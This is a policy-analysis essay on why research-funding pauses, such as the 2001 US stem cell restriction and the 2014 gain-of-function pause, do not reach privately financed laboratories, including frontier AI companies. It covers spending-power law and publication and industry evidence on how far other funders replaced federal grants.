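# Why pauses enforced through research funding do not reach privately financed laboratories

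## Refusing to pay for research and forbidding it

A government that objects to a line of research can act as a funder and stop paying for it, or act as a lawmaker and forbid it. A *funding condition* is a rule that binds a researcher or an institution only because it accepts the government's money. A *funding pause* is a temporary refusal to pay for a defined kind of research, which stays lawful throughout. Neither restricts a company that takes no public money. A *prohibition* is a legal rule that forbids an activity, or requires a licence for it, whoever pays, so it binds a company spending its own capital as firmly as a university that depends on grants.

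The United States restricted funding in this way in 2001, for research on stem cells from human embryos, and again in 2014, for experiments that make certain viruses more dangerous. Privately funded work stayed lawful both times. The two episodes bear on whether a government could halt the development of the most capable AI systems by withholding research money. One simple argument is that it could not, because companies and investors pay for that work.

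The President's Council on Bioethics, an advisory body that George W. Bush created, complained in *Monitoring Stem Cell Research* (2004) that both sides of the stem cell debate had blurred the difference between prohibiting embryo research and declining to fund it. The report illustrates the difference with the Dickey Amendment, a clause that Congress has attached to the federal health budget every year since 1996. The amendment bars federal money for creating human embryos for research and for research that destroys them, but does not restrict the same work when it is privately funded. The University of Wisconsin scientists who reported the first isolation of human embryonic stem cells, in 1998, had used only private money.

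Critics of the 2001 policy nonetheless said that Bush had "effectively banned" the research. Berkowitz (2004), in *The Meaning of Federal Funding*, an essay appended to the council's report, answered that they had confused a limit on funding with a ban. He argued that nobody has a constitutional right to federal funding, and that those who fail to get it can look for money elsewhere. This is legally correct but doesn't fully answer the critics, who said only that the research was "effectively" banned. Berkowitz himself concedes that American biomedical research had come to depend heavily on government support. Where a government pays for nearly all the research in a field, and nobody else is able and willing to replace that money, a refusal to pay will stop the research about as effectively as a statute would.

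Whether a refusal to fund research succeeds also depends on its purpose. The council described public funding as a declaration of national endorsement, and it read the 2001 policy as an attempt to avoid encouraging the future destruction of embryos. On that reading, the policy did not fail when private laboratories continued the research. But a pause meant to prevent an accident can fail if private laboratories continue, because a virus can escape from them as well as from public ones.

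### The power to spend

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to spend for the "general Welfare". The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Funding Conditions* (2026) explains that the Supreme Court has read this power broadly since 1936, allowing Congress to pay for things it has no separate power to regulate and to attach conditions to the money. The conditions need not concern how the recipient uses the money. For example, Congress withholds part of a state's highway funds if the state sets its drinking age below 21. Courts require the terms to be clear in advance and related to the purpose of the spending, and they do not allow Congress to coerce the states or impose a condition that violates another part of the Constitution. The requirement that conditions relate to the spending's purpose is weak in practice, and the Supreme Court has never struck down a condition for breaching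 it.

Congress cannot use its spending power to command people who have not agreed to the conditions attached to the money. In *Landor v. Louisiana Department of Corrections and Public Safety* (2026), Damon Landor, a Rastafarian prisoner, alleged that officers had forcibly shaved his head, and he sued them personally. The state prison system had accepted federal money on terms protecting prisoners' religious practice, but the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Landor, six to three, because the officers themselves had never agreed to anything with the federal government. The majority reasoned that the spending power includes no power to regulate conduct, so a funding condition works like a contract and binds only those who knowingly consented to it. Landor also argued that the officers were indirect recipients, since their wages came from a department that took federal funds. The majority rejected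 this argument because it would let Congress directly regulate anyone who received even a penny of federal money.

*Landor* concerned damages against prison officers, but its reasoning is general, and a company that takes no federal research money is even less connected to a funding agreement than the officers were. The opinion contrasts spending conditions with laws that rest on a power to regulate. Congress, for example, uses its power over interstate commerce to require airlines to hold federal certificates, and it does not need their consent.

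The usual penalty for breaking a funding condition is the loss of the funds, which can be severe. *The Missing Constitutional Law of Executive Conditions* (2026), a law review article, describes how American hospitals desegregated. A federal court had already held racial segregation in federally funded hospitals unconstitutional, but it remained common across the South. In 1965 compliance with civil rights law became a condition of payment under Medicare, the new federal insurance programme for the elderly, and most hospitals desegregated within months. The condition achieved what the ruling alone had not, because hospitals needed the money. A funder's *leverage* depends on how much federal money a recipient stands to lose, compared with how much the recipient values what the government wants stopped. A funder therefore has no leverage over a laboratory with no federal income.

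Funding rules have the advantage of being faster to impose than prohibitions. A prohibition ordinarily needs a statute or a regulation authorised by one. An agency that awards grants already chooses which proposals to support, so it can stop funding a certain kind overnight. Bush announced the stem cell policy in a speech on 9 August 2001. The National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of biomedical research, then set the cut-off for eligible cells at nine o'clock that evening, according to an update from NIH (2001) later that month. The virus pause took effect the day it was announced, which surprised many researchers, as Scientific American's *U.S. Suspends Risky Disease Research* reported. Such rules can be lifted just as fast. Barack Obama ended the 2001 restriction with an executive order in March 2009.

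An agency may impose a funding condition only if Congress, which controls federal spending, has delegated the authority to do so, and courts disagree about how much a given statute delegates. The Congressional Research Service describes a dispute over federal grants for local law enforcement, in which the Justice Department required applicants to certify that they complied with a law on sharing immigration information. Three appeals courts found that the grant statute gave the department no such authority, and a fourth found that it did. Such disputes have multiplied under the second Trump administration, which has used conditions extensively without new legislation and has drawn scores of lawsuits, some of them over research grants it cut off. A pause that withholds only new money needs less legal authority than one that cancels grants already running. The 2014 pause mostly took the first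 approach. An official set of answers from the U.S. Government (2014) explains that contract work in progress had to stop, but researchers with running grants were only asked to pause.

### The two precedents

An embryonic stem cell can develop into all or nearly all of the body's cell types. Scientists obtain these cells by removing the inner cells of a human embryo about a week old, which destroys the embryo, and growing them in culture. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2001) defines the resulting *stem cell line* as a mass of cells descended from the original and sharing its genetic characteristics. A line can keep dividing indefinitely, so its owner can send batches to other laboratories for years. From August 2001 until March 2009, the federal government paid for research on lines that already existed when Bush announced the policy, but not on lines derived from embryos destroyed afterwards.

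*Gain-of-function research*, in the broad sense, covers any experiment that gives an organism a new or stronger property. Much of it is uncontroversial, and the policies discussed here concern only a small subset, in which the organism is a pathogen and the new property could make it more dangerous to people. In October 2014 the U.S. government stopped releasing new money for experiments likely to make influenza viruses, or the viruses that cause the severe respiratory diseases SARS and MERS, more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the respiratory route (U.S. Government, 2014). The pause lasted until 2017.

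A *frontier AI company* trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, which can handle many kinds of task, from writing software to answering questions about chemistry or law. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are American examples.

### The argument

Set out in steps, the argument that a funding pause would not halt frontier AI research runs as follows.

1. A funding condition binds only those who take the money.
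2. When the government declines to pay for a piece of research, other funders can pay for it instead.
3. Research that private money already pays for continues.
4. Private money pays for almost all frontier AI research.

Therefore a funding pause would not halt frontier AI research.

After *Landor* the first premise is close to settled law, but an institution that takes federal money for one project may find that the terms cover its other projects too. The President's Council on Bioethics observed that funded institutions are inclined, and have strong administrative incentives, to follow federal ethical standards in everything they do. An *institution-wide condition* requires this for all the relevant work at an institution, including work that somebody else pays for. A funder can use such a condition to reach privately paid research at a university that also depends on grants, but not research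 at a company that has accepted no funding.

The word "can" is the weak point of the second premise. Permission to look for other money is of little use if no foundation, state government or company wants to provide it. The premise is therefore a prediction about other funders, and it may hold in a field close to a commercial product but fail in one that interests only public health agencies.

The problem with the third premise is that people may not do everything the law allows. Private laboratories draw on published findings and trained staff that public money paid for. Investors may take a refusal to fund as a warning that a prohibition will follow. Scientists may also stop because they share the government's worry. The 2014 announcement relied on this when it encouraged researchers without federal funding to join a voluntary pause. The government asked because a funding pause gave it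 no power to order them to stop. The legal position does not determine how many agreed.

Only the fourth premise is about AI, and it states the main difference between AI and the biological cases. The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research with Pathogens* (2025) cites an estimate by the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific that about a quarter of American research on human pathogens takes place in the private sector. The figure is a rough guide at best, because it measures where the work happens rather than who pays for it, and it covers far more than the few experiments that worry policymakers. Even so, with three quarters of the work happening outside the private sector, a public funder probably has a good deal of funding to withhold, whereas it has very little to withhold from frontier AI if the fourth premise is right.

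### Counting what stops

The premises can fail separately and by degrees, so it helps to put them into one sum. The formula below is a bookkeeping aid for comparing cases, with no established model behind it. Let F be the fraction of a research activity that a funding pause stops. Then

F = s(1 − r) + (1 − s)c

The *federal share*, s, is the fraction of the activity that the federal government pays for, or would pay for without the restriction. The *replacement rate*, r, is the fraction of the withheld federal support that other funders replace. The *indirect effect*, c, is the fraction of the research not covered by the funding condition that stops anyway, through lost knowledge, investor caution or voluntary restraint. The first term is the public work that no other funder takes over, and the second is the private work that stops although no rule requires it to.

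In an imaginary field of 100 equal projects with s = 0.6, r = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the government would have paid for 60. Other funders rescue half of those, so 30 stop. A tenth of the 40 projects that never depended on federal money also stop, which adds 4. The pause halts 34 of the 100 projects, so F is 0.34.

The second premise amounts to the claim that r is close to 1, the third that c is close to 0, and the fourth that s is close to 0 in frontier AI. The first premise justifies splitting the field into two terms. That split no longer holds under an institution-wide condition, which also stops some privately paid projects, so the formula will understate the effect unless those projects are counted separately. The critics who spoke of an effective ban in 2001 were essentially claiming that s was near 1 and r near 0. In that case F is near 1, and the legal difference between refusing to pay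 for research and forbidding it matters little in practice.

The definition of s includes money the government *would* have spent because past spending is a poor baseline in the stem cell case. Before August 2001 the federal government had never paid for research on human embryonic stem cells, and the Congressional Research Service's *Stem Cell Research* describes Bush's decision as the first to allow such funding. The federal share had been zero, so the restriction took nothing away from past spending, but it may have taken away a great deal of what a more permissive policy would have paid for. Spending under that hypothetical policy is the useful baseline, but nobody can observe it directly, and r and c can't be observed directly either.

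The sum also leaves out timing and importance. A project that resumes with foundation money after three years counts as replaced, even if the government wanted only a three-year delay. A project that stops is counted the same way whether it was routine or the only one of its kind.

For frontier AI, s is very small, so the first term of the formula is also very small whatever the value of r, and F is close to c. It therefore hardly matters whether other funders would replace lost grants, the main point of dispute in the biological cases. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the third premise, that companies spending their own money would carry on much as before.

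## The 2001 stem cell restriction and the money that replaced federal grants

In the two biological cases, the effect of the pause depends in large part on how much other funders replaced federal grants. The 2001 stem cell policy is the better case for measuring this because the restriction lasted more than seven years, other funders could step in from the first day, and several research groups have since counted the papers that scientists published.

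### What the policy paid for

Bush's policy set three conditions on federal money for research on an existing stem cell line, according to the White House. The embryo had to be left over from fertility treatment, and the donors had to have given informed consent without being offered money. The government would not pay to make or study newer lines, to create embryos for research, or to clone embryos. Companies, charities, states and cities could still pay for research on any line.

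The 2001 policy expanded federal funding for human embryonic stem cell research, which had previously received none. The White House stressed that point in July 2006, on the day Bush vetoed a bill to widen the policy. NIH approved its first spending on the research in February 2002, and the amounts then grew. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) puts federal spending at about $24 million in 2005, and the Congressional Research Service lists $88 million for fiscal year 2008.

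The 2001 policy was a restriction only by comparison with the one it replaced. The Dickey–Wicker Amendment already barred federal funding for research that destroys embryos. In January 1999 Harriet Rabb, the health department's chief lawyer, concluded that the amendment did not cover research on stem cells that had already been extracted, because the cells could not develop into a human being and so were not legally embryos. The government could therefore fund research on the cells as long as other money had paid for the extraction. NIH issued guidelines on this basis in August 2000, under Bill Clinton. They would have allowed grants for work on any line derived without federal money from surplus fertility-clinic embryos, regardless of when it was derived.

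Neither Clinton nor Bush offered to pay for making new stem cell lines, which the rider forbade under both. Clinton's guidelines would have let a university scientist use a federal grant to study a new line that a private laboratory had made. Bush's 2001 policy withheld federal money for using these newer lines. Some research on the policy's effects treats the making of lines as the work it targeted, which is not quite right.

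NIH never awarded a grant under the Clinton guidelines. It accepted applications until March 2001, but the new administration postponed the review meeting scheduled for that April. According to press reports cited by the Congressional Research Service, only three applications had arrived by then, and one applicant had withdrawn. Scientists probably saw little point in writing proposals that a new president might refuse. Roger Pedersen, a leading stem cell researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, decided to move his laboratory to Britain, where he could hope for public support. A more permissive American policy was still a realistic alternative. The House of Representatives passed a bill for one in 2005 and the Senate passed it in 2006. Both houses passed another in 2007, and Bush vetoed both bills.

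### The shrinking list of usable lines

The policy's practical effect depended on how well the old lines could replace new ones. In August 2001 the White House cited more than 60 lines, in about a dozen laboratories in the United States, Australia, India, Israel and Sweden. An NIH registry later listed 78. But in the spring of 2002 a federally funded scientist could obtain only one or two of them, according to NIH's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. The number available had reached 12 by September 2003, after NIH paid the owners to make their lines fit for distribution, and was 21 when the restriction ended in 2009.

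The early figures were high partly because of how NIH defined eligibility. The derivation of a line only had to have begun by the cut-off time, and NIH counted the destruction of the embryo as the beginning, so the list could include cultures before anyone had shown they would grow. A news item, *Harvard scientists giving free access to new stem cell lines* (2004), reported that 16 of the 78 might be useless to scientists. By that spring only 18 were both available and useful, and Harvard Gazette's *Ethical divide affects stem cell funding* blamed intellectual property, the logistics of dealing with foreign laboratories, and cells that did not thrive. Whoever had made a line still owned it, so buyers might have to negotiate terms with each owner and pay up to $5,000.

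Scientists had used 1990s techniques to make the lines that were eligible for federal funding, and the Congressional Research Service describes these lines as harder to work with and less genetically stable than newer ones. Most had grown on layers of mouse cells, which contaminated them and made them poorly suited to treating patients. Meanwhile, the number of ineligible lines kept growing. One survey counted 414 human embryonic stem cell lines in at least 20 countries by January 2006.

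Some of the crowding of American scientists onto a few old stem cell lines would probably have happened even without the short list of approved lines. *Differential Impact of Science Policy on Subfields of Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research* (Moon and Cho, 2014) cites a count in which researchers were actively using only four of the approved lines. *Scope and Impact of International Research in Human Pluripotent Stem Cells* (Löser, Kobold and colleagues, 2012) reports that scientists favour certain lines whatever their country's policy, and attributes this to cumulative advantage, in which a line that many laboratories already use attracts still more users.

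### Keeping federal money apart

A scientist with federal grants could still work on a new stem cell line, provided that no federal money supported the work, even indirectly. For some months it was unclear how strict a separation this required. *US stem cell rules clarified* (Brickley, 2002) reported that lawyers had feared an institution might put all of its federal funding at risk if any government money supported research on an ineligible line. In March 2002 NIH announced that careful bookkeeping would be enough.

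NIH told scientists that they could derive new stem cell lines in the same university laboratory that housed their federal projects, provided they kept the costs separate. A laboratory could not charge a federal grant for the hours that staff spent on a new line, for equipment or culture supplies used in that work, or for a trip to a conference to present the results. The university also had to keep the work out of its overhead claims, through which the government pays part of the cost of buildings and administration.

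Many institutions did more than these rules required. Furman and colleagues write that scientists had to set up physically separate laboratories, and the Congressional Research Service describes a requirement to build duplicate ones, but NIH's answers impose no such requirement. Institutions were probably being cautious. Universities received nearly two-thirds of their research budgets from the federal government, according to California Healthline's *Federal Funding Rules Complicate Stem Cell Research*, a summary of a Los Angeles Times report, and a violation could bring civil or criminal penalties as well as the loss of funds. An NIH spokesman said the agency would help anyone who had mixed the money by mistake to fix the error, but few administrators would have wanted to rely on that.

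Researchers bought second sets of equipment. At the Burnham Institute in La Jolla, Jeanne Loring designed labels to distinguish privately funded equipment from the rest. The University of California, Los Angeles instead split its costs by the hours researchers spent on each kind of stem cell line.

The rules reduced how much research the replacement money could fund, because some of that money went to duplicate equipment needed only for compliance, such as a second microscope in a building that already had one. They also favoured universities rich enough to equip a second laboratory.

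### Who paid instead

Private money had funded the field from the start. Geron, a California biotechnology company, financed both groups that announced human embryonic stem cells in November 1998, one at the University of Wisconsin and the other at Johns Hopkins University. It continued to support James Thomson, who led the Wisconsin group, after 2001.

The best-known project to use private money in place of federal support was at Harvard. It was led by Douglas Melton, a biologist whose two children had juvenile diabetes, a disease that stem cells might one day help to treat. His group worked with a Boston fertility clinic. According to a history by Harvard's department of molecular and cellular biology, the main funding dates to November 2000, when the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research charity, agreed to provide it. Harvard and the Juvenile Diabetes Research Foundation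 added more. In early 2001 the group turned to building a laboratory with no links to publicly funded research.

*Derivation of embryonic stem-cell lines from human blastocysts* (Cowan, Klimanskaya and colleagues, March 2004) described the 17 new lines that resulted. According to California Healthline's *Harvard Scientists Create 17 New Stem Cell Lines, Will Allow Free Access*, the group had started with 344 donated embryos and offered the cells to other scientists free of charge. One privately financed project had produced almost as many lines as the entire federal list could then supply.

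This project is an imperfect example of private money replacing grants lost to the 2001 restriction, because the Howard Hughes Medical Institute committed itself nine months before Bush's announcement. The institute was making up for money that the Dickey Amendment withheld, and would presumably have done so under Clinton's guidelines too. The project does show that replacement can be slow even with willing donors, since more than three years passed between the first funding and the publication of the lines.

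Donations grew after the policy took effect. Harvard's Stem Cell Institute, founded in 2004, began handing out nearly $1.8 million in grants in 2005. By 2006 it had attracted about $50 million from donors, and in 2009 it paid out $15.6 million, some from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. Cornell, Johns Hopkins, Stanford and several other institutions each received private pledges of more than $10 million. Nobody kept a full account, but Furman and colleagues judge that private funding for the field roughly matched public funding in the years after 2001.

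State governments began funding the research later, and with larger sums. New Jersey's governor announced a stem cell institute in early 2004, with $6.5 million to start it. At about the same time, the Harvard Gazette reported growing support in California for a $3 billion ballot measure, which voters approved that November as Proposition 71. Connecticut, Illinois, Maryland, Massachusetts, New York and Wisconsin also authorised money. The states wanted to stop scientists and biotechnology firms from leaving, a motive that a foundation would not have. Vakili, McGahan and colleagues (2015), in *Progress in Human Embryonic Stem Cell Research in the United States*, put state support for this research at $250 million in 2007. That is nearly three times what NIH spent on it in the following budget year.

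States were much slower to spend money than to promise it. No state paid for research projects until New Jersey did in December 2005. By 2007, according to Furman and colleagues, only a limited fraction of the money states had approved had gone to research grants. Some of the approved money was for facilities.

### Counting the papers

Furman and colleagues tried to estimate how human embryonic stem cell research in the United States would have grown without the 2001 policy. A simple count of American papers before and after 2001 would show little of the policy's effect, because the field was three years old and growing almost everywhere. They started with 16 papers that an NIH review of June 2001 had identified as the field's foundations. They counted the later papers that cited them each year, separating those with an American corresponding author from the rest. They did the same for 51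 founding papers on RNA interference, a technique for switching off individual genes. American scientists had made breakthroughs in both fields in 1998, and both had spread abroad at similar rates by 2000, but only stem cell research became subject to a funding restriction.

The method, known as difference-in-differences, comes down to a ratio of ratios:

R = (American ÷ foreign papers on stem cells) ÷ (American ÷ foreign papers on RNA interference)

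The authors compare R after 2000 with its earlier level, which they set at 1. Dividing by foreign papers removes whatever speeds up or slows down a field everywhere. Dividing by the second field removes any general drift of science away from the United States. (The actual calculation is a regression, which also adjusts for the age and popularity of each founding paper.)

American output fell to 51% below the expected level in 2001 and 59% below in 2002–03, then recovered to 29% below in 2004–07. By 2007 the estimated gap was 21% and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The study's summary estimate for the years after the policy is a shortfall of 35–40%.

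The August 2001 announcement can hardly explain that year's fall, because research takes roughly six months to a year to reach print. Furman and colleagues attribute the fall to uncertainty after the 2000 election, when nobody knew whether the new president would allow any funding at all. Their measurements therefore partly reflect doubt about the rules, which may have affected the later figures too. The yearly estimates are also noisy. The 1999 estimate is already as low as 0.64, even though there was no policy to react to yet.

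The size of the gap also depends on the comparison field. With neighbouring papers from the same journals in place of RNA interference, the shortfall was 46% in 2002–03 and about 22% in 2004–07. With other kinds of stem cell research, it was 36% in the first period and had vanished by the second. The paper questions this last comparison, with some reason, because a scientist who gave up on human embryonic cells could easily have switched to mouse or adult ones. Every comparison still shows a deep dip in 2002–03 followed by a recovery.

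The recovery was uneven. Output at the 25 highest-ranked American universities dipped in 2002 and 2003, then returned almost to the expected level, but at other American institutions it had not fully recovered by 2007. Papers that Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell behind only in 2001, while papers by Americans alone were affected more. Little state money had arrived when the rebound began in 2004, so private donors and foreign partners probably contributed more to its early stages.

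Vakili and colleagues appear to reach the opposite conclusion, that the policy had no significant effect on the total amount of American research. They searched a large database of journals and found 1,847 papers on human embryonic stem cells published up to 2010. Authors in the United States accounted for 34% of them, compared with 31% in other stem cell research and 34% in RNA interference, so by this measure the restricted field did no worse than the unrestricted ones.

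Sorting the papers by date resolves most of the disagreement. Only 42 of the 1,847 appeared in the first five years after the 1998 discovery, so the years in which Furman and colleagues found the deepest shortfall make up a tiny part of the total. The American share averaged over the whole decade would barely change even if American work had stopped completely in 2002. Vakili and colleagues mention an early lag, and their figures are good evidence that the United States caught up, but those figures don't rule out losses in the meantime.

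Stem cell publication trends were similar across states until about 2007, when output rose in the five states that had begun funding the research in 2005–06 and fell in the states that never did. States with strong laboratories were also the most likely to vote for funding, which weakens the inference that funding caused the gap. But the gap opened soon after the money arrived, so the money probably explains part of it. The field became more concentrated as a result, with California alone producing 30% of the publications.

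The findings of Löser and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the others. They counted only papers that reported experiments with the cells, and found that American groups produced 41.2% of them in 2002–06 and 41.6% in 2007–11. Both periods fall after the policy, so the steady share doesn't show whether there was a drop in 2001. The conflict is over 2003, which Furman and colleagues identify as the low point, but in which Löser and colleagues found that American groups produced 14 of the world's 31 experimental papers, or 45%. Part of the explanation must be that the two groups counted different things, since a paper that cites a founding discovery may be a review or may concern a related kind of cell. The 2003 total is also so small that a few papers either way would noticeably change the American share.

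Löser and colleagues also object that RNA interference is a poor yardstick because it needs no rare cells or special training, and so could spread much faster. But the comparison with foreign papers already allows for any difficulty in taking up stem cell work that was the same everywhere. The difficulty would matter only if it held Americans back more than others, and it may have during these years, since the policy itself limited which cells they could easily get.

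Moon and Cho sorted 993 papers in the field from 1998 to 2008 by subject, crediting each paper to every country with an author on it. The US share of all human embryonic stem cell research rose after 2001, from 22% in 1998–2001 to 30% in 2002–05. Over the same periods, the US share of research on deriving new lines fell from 25% to 14%, before rebounding to 27% in 2006–08.

Vakili and colleagues cite this result as a reduction of 6.12% and treat it as minor, but the figure is a gap of 6.12 percentage points between the American share of derivation research and the American share of the whole field, averaged over all eleven years. In 2002–05 the gap was nearly 16 points. These percentages are based on very few papers. The United States had two derivation papers in the first period, five in the second (2002–05) and thirty in the third. If it had matched its share of the whole field in 2002–05,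 it would have had about eleven. Moon and Cho found the papers by searching for terms such as "in vitro fertilization" and "clone cells", which is a rough way to identify work on new lines. Still, a shortfall of about half is large, and Americans wrote only one of the five papers from 2002–05 without a foreign co-author.

Withheld grants are a poor explanation for this decline, because the Dickey Amendment would have denied federal grants for derivation whichever policy was in force. A more likely explanation is that there was less reason to make new lines, because many of the scientists who might have used them depended on federal money and could not study them. In the formula, that would count as an indirect effect on private work rather than a failure to replace federal grants.

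### Estimating the replacement rate

The figures of Furman and colleagues give F, the fraction of research that stopped, and F can be turned into a rough estimate of r. One adjustment is necessary. The government went on paying for research on old lines, so s here has to mean the share of the field for which it *withheld* money. If indirect effects are set aside by putting c at zero, the formula reduces to F = s(1 − r), which gives

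r = 1 − F/s

Nobody knows s, so the table tries three values.

| Years | Shortfall, F | r if s = 0.6 | r if s = 0.8 | r if s = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002–03 | 0.59 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.41 |
| 2004–07 | 0.29 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 2007 alone | 0.21 | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.79 |

Whichever value of s is right, other funders replaced less than half of the missing support in the first two years and more than half later. If s was below 0.59, no replacement rate explains the early shortfall, and some research that never depended on federal money must also have stopped. That is quite possible, because private funding was about as large as public funding.

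The true rates may have been higher than these, for two reasons. Any indirect effect would account for part of F and leave less to attribute to failed replacement. The shortfall may also be overstated, because it compares American output with foreign output. Vakili and colleagues cite interviews in China, India and Brazil in which scientists described American reluctance as an opening for their own countries. If foreign laboratories expanded for that reason, American research would seem to have shrunk more than it did.

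Some of the later recovery in American output may have come from federal grants for work on approved lines, rather than from money that replaced those grants. A federally funded scientist could get one or two approved lines in early 2002 and 18 by the spring of 2004, just as output began to recover. Furman and colleagues found that the richest universities recovered best, which suggests that private money mattered a great deal, but does not show how much of the recovery came from each source.

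Budgets give a cruder estimate. After Obama lifted the restriction, NIH spending on human embryonic stem cells rose from $88 million in the 2008 budget year to $126 million in 2010, excluding temporary stimulus money. If the policy had been withholding roughly that difference of $38 million each year, state support in 2007 was more than six times as large, and other funders had more than replaced the missing grants in dollars by the time the restriction ended. The papers suggest a less complete recovery, perhaps because the states paid for buildings as well as experiments and because the money was slow to reach laboratories. The increase may also understate how much federal money scientists had wanted earlier, because by 2008 some were turning to a new method that gave skin cells the properties of embryonic ones without using an embryo.

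The evidence suggests that r was below a half until 2003 and well above it by 2007, with the best-endowed universities close to full replacement from 2004. A government that wanted only a two- or three-year delay would have achieved much of it in American laboratories, but the restriction would not have ended the research and would have moved some of it to richer universities, a few generous states and partners overseas.

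These rates may not apply to other fields. Human embryonic stem cell research was cheap compared with other medical research, and it was expected to lead to treatments for diseases that wealthy donors and organised patient groups cared about. Furman and colleagues caution that substitution on this scale may be possible only at certain institutions and in similarly small fields.

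## What the restriction did to private work it did not cover

If the third premise of the argument is right, privately funded research went on as before under the 2001 policy, and the indirect effect, c, was zero. Cell therapy, the treatment of patients with living cells, is the natural industry to check, because any company hoping to make a medical product from embryonic stem cells would have belonged to it. American companies did start fewer cell therapy projects for a time, but it is much less clear that the policy caused the decline.

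### How a grant restriction can reach a company

Many medical products begin with a discovery that a university laboratory patents and licenses to a company. A restriction on grants can therefore leave companies with less to license a few years later. *Public Research, Technology Licensing, and IP Commercialization* (Huang and Jong, 2014) cites a survey in which 31% of new drugs and medical products from 1986 to 1994 depended on recent academic research, compared with 15% of new products across all industries. In a second survey, from 1994, 41% of pharmaceutical research and development built on findings from public research, and 35% relied on instruments or techniques it had produced.

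Companies also hire scientists who trained on federal grants, and they turn to university collaborators when unforeseen problems arise. Huang and Jong argue that good researchers avoid a field with poor academic prospects, which makes it harder for companies to assemble a team. Charities may not fill this gap, because they tend to fund specific projects that match their own priorities, according to *How Early Stage Science Drives Medical Innovation* (2025), a report by the think tank ITIF. Public money is a large part of biotechnology funding even where private investors are most active. In 2012 venture capitalists put $104 million into new biotechnology firms in Silicon Valley, while NIH gave $258 million to the region's three research universities and another $41 million directly to its start-ups.

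A restriction may also frighten investors, who could take it as a sign that a prohibition will follow or that the field will have fewer scientists to draw on. A new therapy needs several rounds of investment, as well as manufacturers and partners for clinical trials, so each investor has to guess whether the others will stay. Investors' confidence can collapse within months, whereas a shortage of discoveries or trained staff takes years to develop. They can also lose confidence in research that the policy does not restrict, if they fail to distinguish embryonic stem cells from other kinds.

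### American cell therapy companies after 2001

Huang and Jong looked for these effects in two commercial databases, one of technology deals and one of treatments in development. The restriction applied only in the United States, so they used foreign companies as the comparison. In 2002 American companies moved 26 new cell therapies into preclinical or clinical testing, and foreign companies moved 5. In 2005 American companies moved 10 and foreign companies moved 24, but American companies led again in 2006. Huang and Jong conclude that the restriction reduced the number of American projects until state programmes, such as California's, began to fill the gap.

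The dates fit this explanation badly. The American peak came in 2002, the first full year under the policy. A delayed decline would make sense if the policy worked by cutting off university discoveries, since companies had presumably spent years preparing the treatments that entered testing in 2002. But then the recovery came too soon, because the first state research grants came only in December 2005 and could hardly have produced treatments ready for testing in 2006. Investors' confidence could have recovered that fast, perhaps after California's funding vote in November 2004. But investors who responded so quickly to good news should also have responded quickly to the bad news of August 2001, and 2002 was a boom year.

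The table uses Huang and Jong's counts and groups 483 projects by starting date, because single years are a poor guide in such a small industry. A project counts as a failure if the company that started it gave it up and found nobody to license it.

| Start years | New US projects per year | New foreign projects per year | US projects that failed | Foreign projects that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
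| 1997–2000 | 10 | 5 | 76% | 79% |
| 2001–03 | 17 | 9 | 92% | 85% |
| 2004–08 | 21 | 21 | 67% | 75% |
| 2009–11 | 17 | 26 | 27% | 24% |

American companies started more projects a year after the policy than before it. Half of their 52 projects from 2001–03 began in 2002, and new projects fell to a low of 10 in 2005, about the average for the late 1990s. The larger change was abroad, where companies went from about 5 new projects a year to more than 20. Some may have seen an opportunity in American hesitation, but foreign companies kept gaining on American ones after Obama lifted the restriction. According to Leiden University's *How public money for science leads to new medicines*, an article about Jong's research, American numbers rose quickly once the restriction ended. That claim is hard to reconcile with these counts or with the American lead in 2006.

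The counts also include every kind of cell therapy, and many of the projects had nothing to do with embryos. In 37% of the American projects, the treatment used the patient's own cells. Trials of embryonic stem cell treatments came much later. Owen-Smith, Scott and McCormick, in *Expand and Regularize Federal Funding for Human Pluripotent Stem Cell Research* (2012), describe the first official approvals as recent. Work on embryonic cells was therefore probably a small part of the rise and fall between 2002 and 2006. Huang and Jong take the broader decline as a sign that the damage spread beyond the restricted field. It may have, but a shortage of science is an unlikely cause, because the policy withheld no money from research on other cells and NIH's total budget roughly doubled between 1995 and 2005. The remaining explanations are nervous investors or the ordinary ups and downs of a young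 industry.

The licensing figures are weak evidence too. American universities took part in 15.8% of cell therapy deals in 1998–2000 (about 10 deals), 10.3% in 2001–03 (about 11) and 16.1% in 2004–07 (about 41). Their share fell after the policy because deals without them grew faster for a few years, not because the universities made fewer. It had already fallen by more than half before 2001, from 34% in the years up to 1997. Foreign universities, which had no such restriction, made one deal in 1998–2000 and none in 2001–03.

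Of the 52 American projects that began in 2001–03, 92% failed, against 85% of the 27 foreign ones, although American projects had previously done slightly better. Both groups were small, however. If the American projects had failed at the foreign rate, about 44 would have failed instead of 48.

Huang and Jong also ran regressions to test whether American projects from 2001–03 failed unusually often, given the trend abroad. The result was only marginally significant with no adjustment for the type of company or project, and it was not significant after they adjusted for the companies' size and age. The effect was strong only in the version with the most adjustments, which predicted failure for 94% of American projects and 82% of foreign ones. That version also adjusts for how long each project lasted and how many clinical trials it reached. Both are partly consequences of failure, since a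 project abandoned early is short and reaches few trials, so adjusting for them can distort the comparison. In another model, which Huang and Jong presented at a conference in Tokyo in November 2014, they pooled American and foreign companies, and projects from 2001–03 did not fail significantly more often than earlier ones.

The researchers found no lasting effect on failure rates. They link the much lower American rate after 2009 to state funding and the end of the restriction, but the foreign rate fell just as far. Most of these later projects were probably too recent to have failed yet.

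The published version, *Public Funding for Science and the Value of Corporate R&D Projects* (Huang and Jong, 2019), covers 570 projects begun between 1986 and 2011 and also reports fewer starts and more abandoned projects. Its explanation gives more weight to uncertainty. A company treats each project as an option, paying to keep it open while the outlook is good and dropping it when the outlook worsens. Doubt about future public funding lowers the option's value even before any university has lost a grant.

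This is close to the idea that investors read the policy as a warning. In 2014 Huang and Jong called their evidence for that idea anecdotal and left it to future research. Jong was more confident in the Leiden article, arguing that public investment creates long-term confidence in a field and that companies prefer to invest where they expect it. That is plausible, but a count of projects doesn't show whether investors lost confidence or companies had nothing to license.

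### What uncertainty did to scientists' plans

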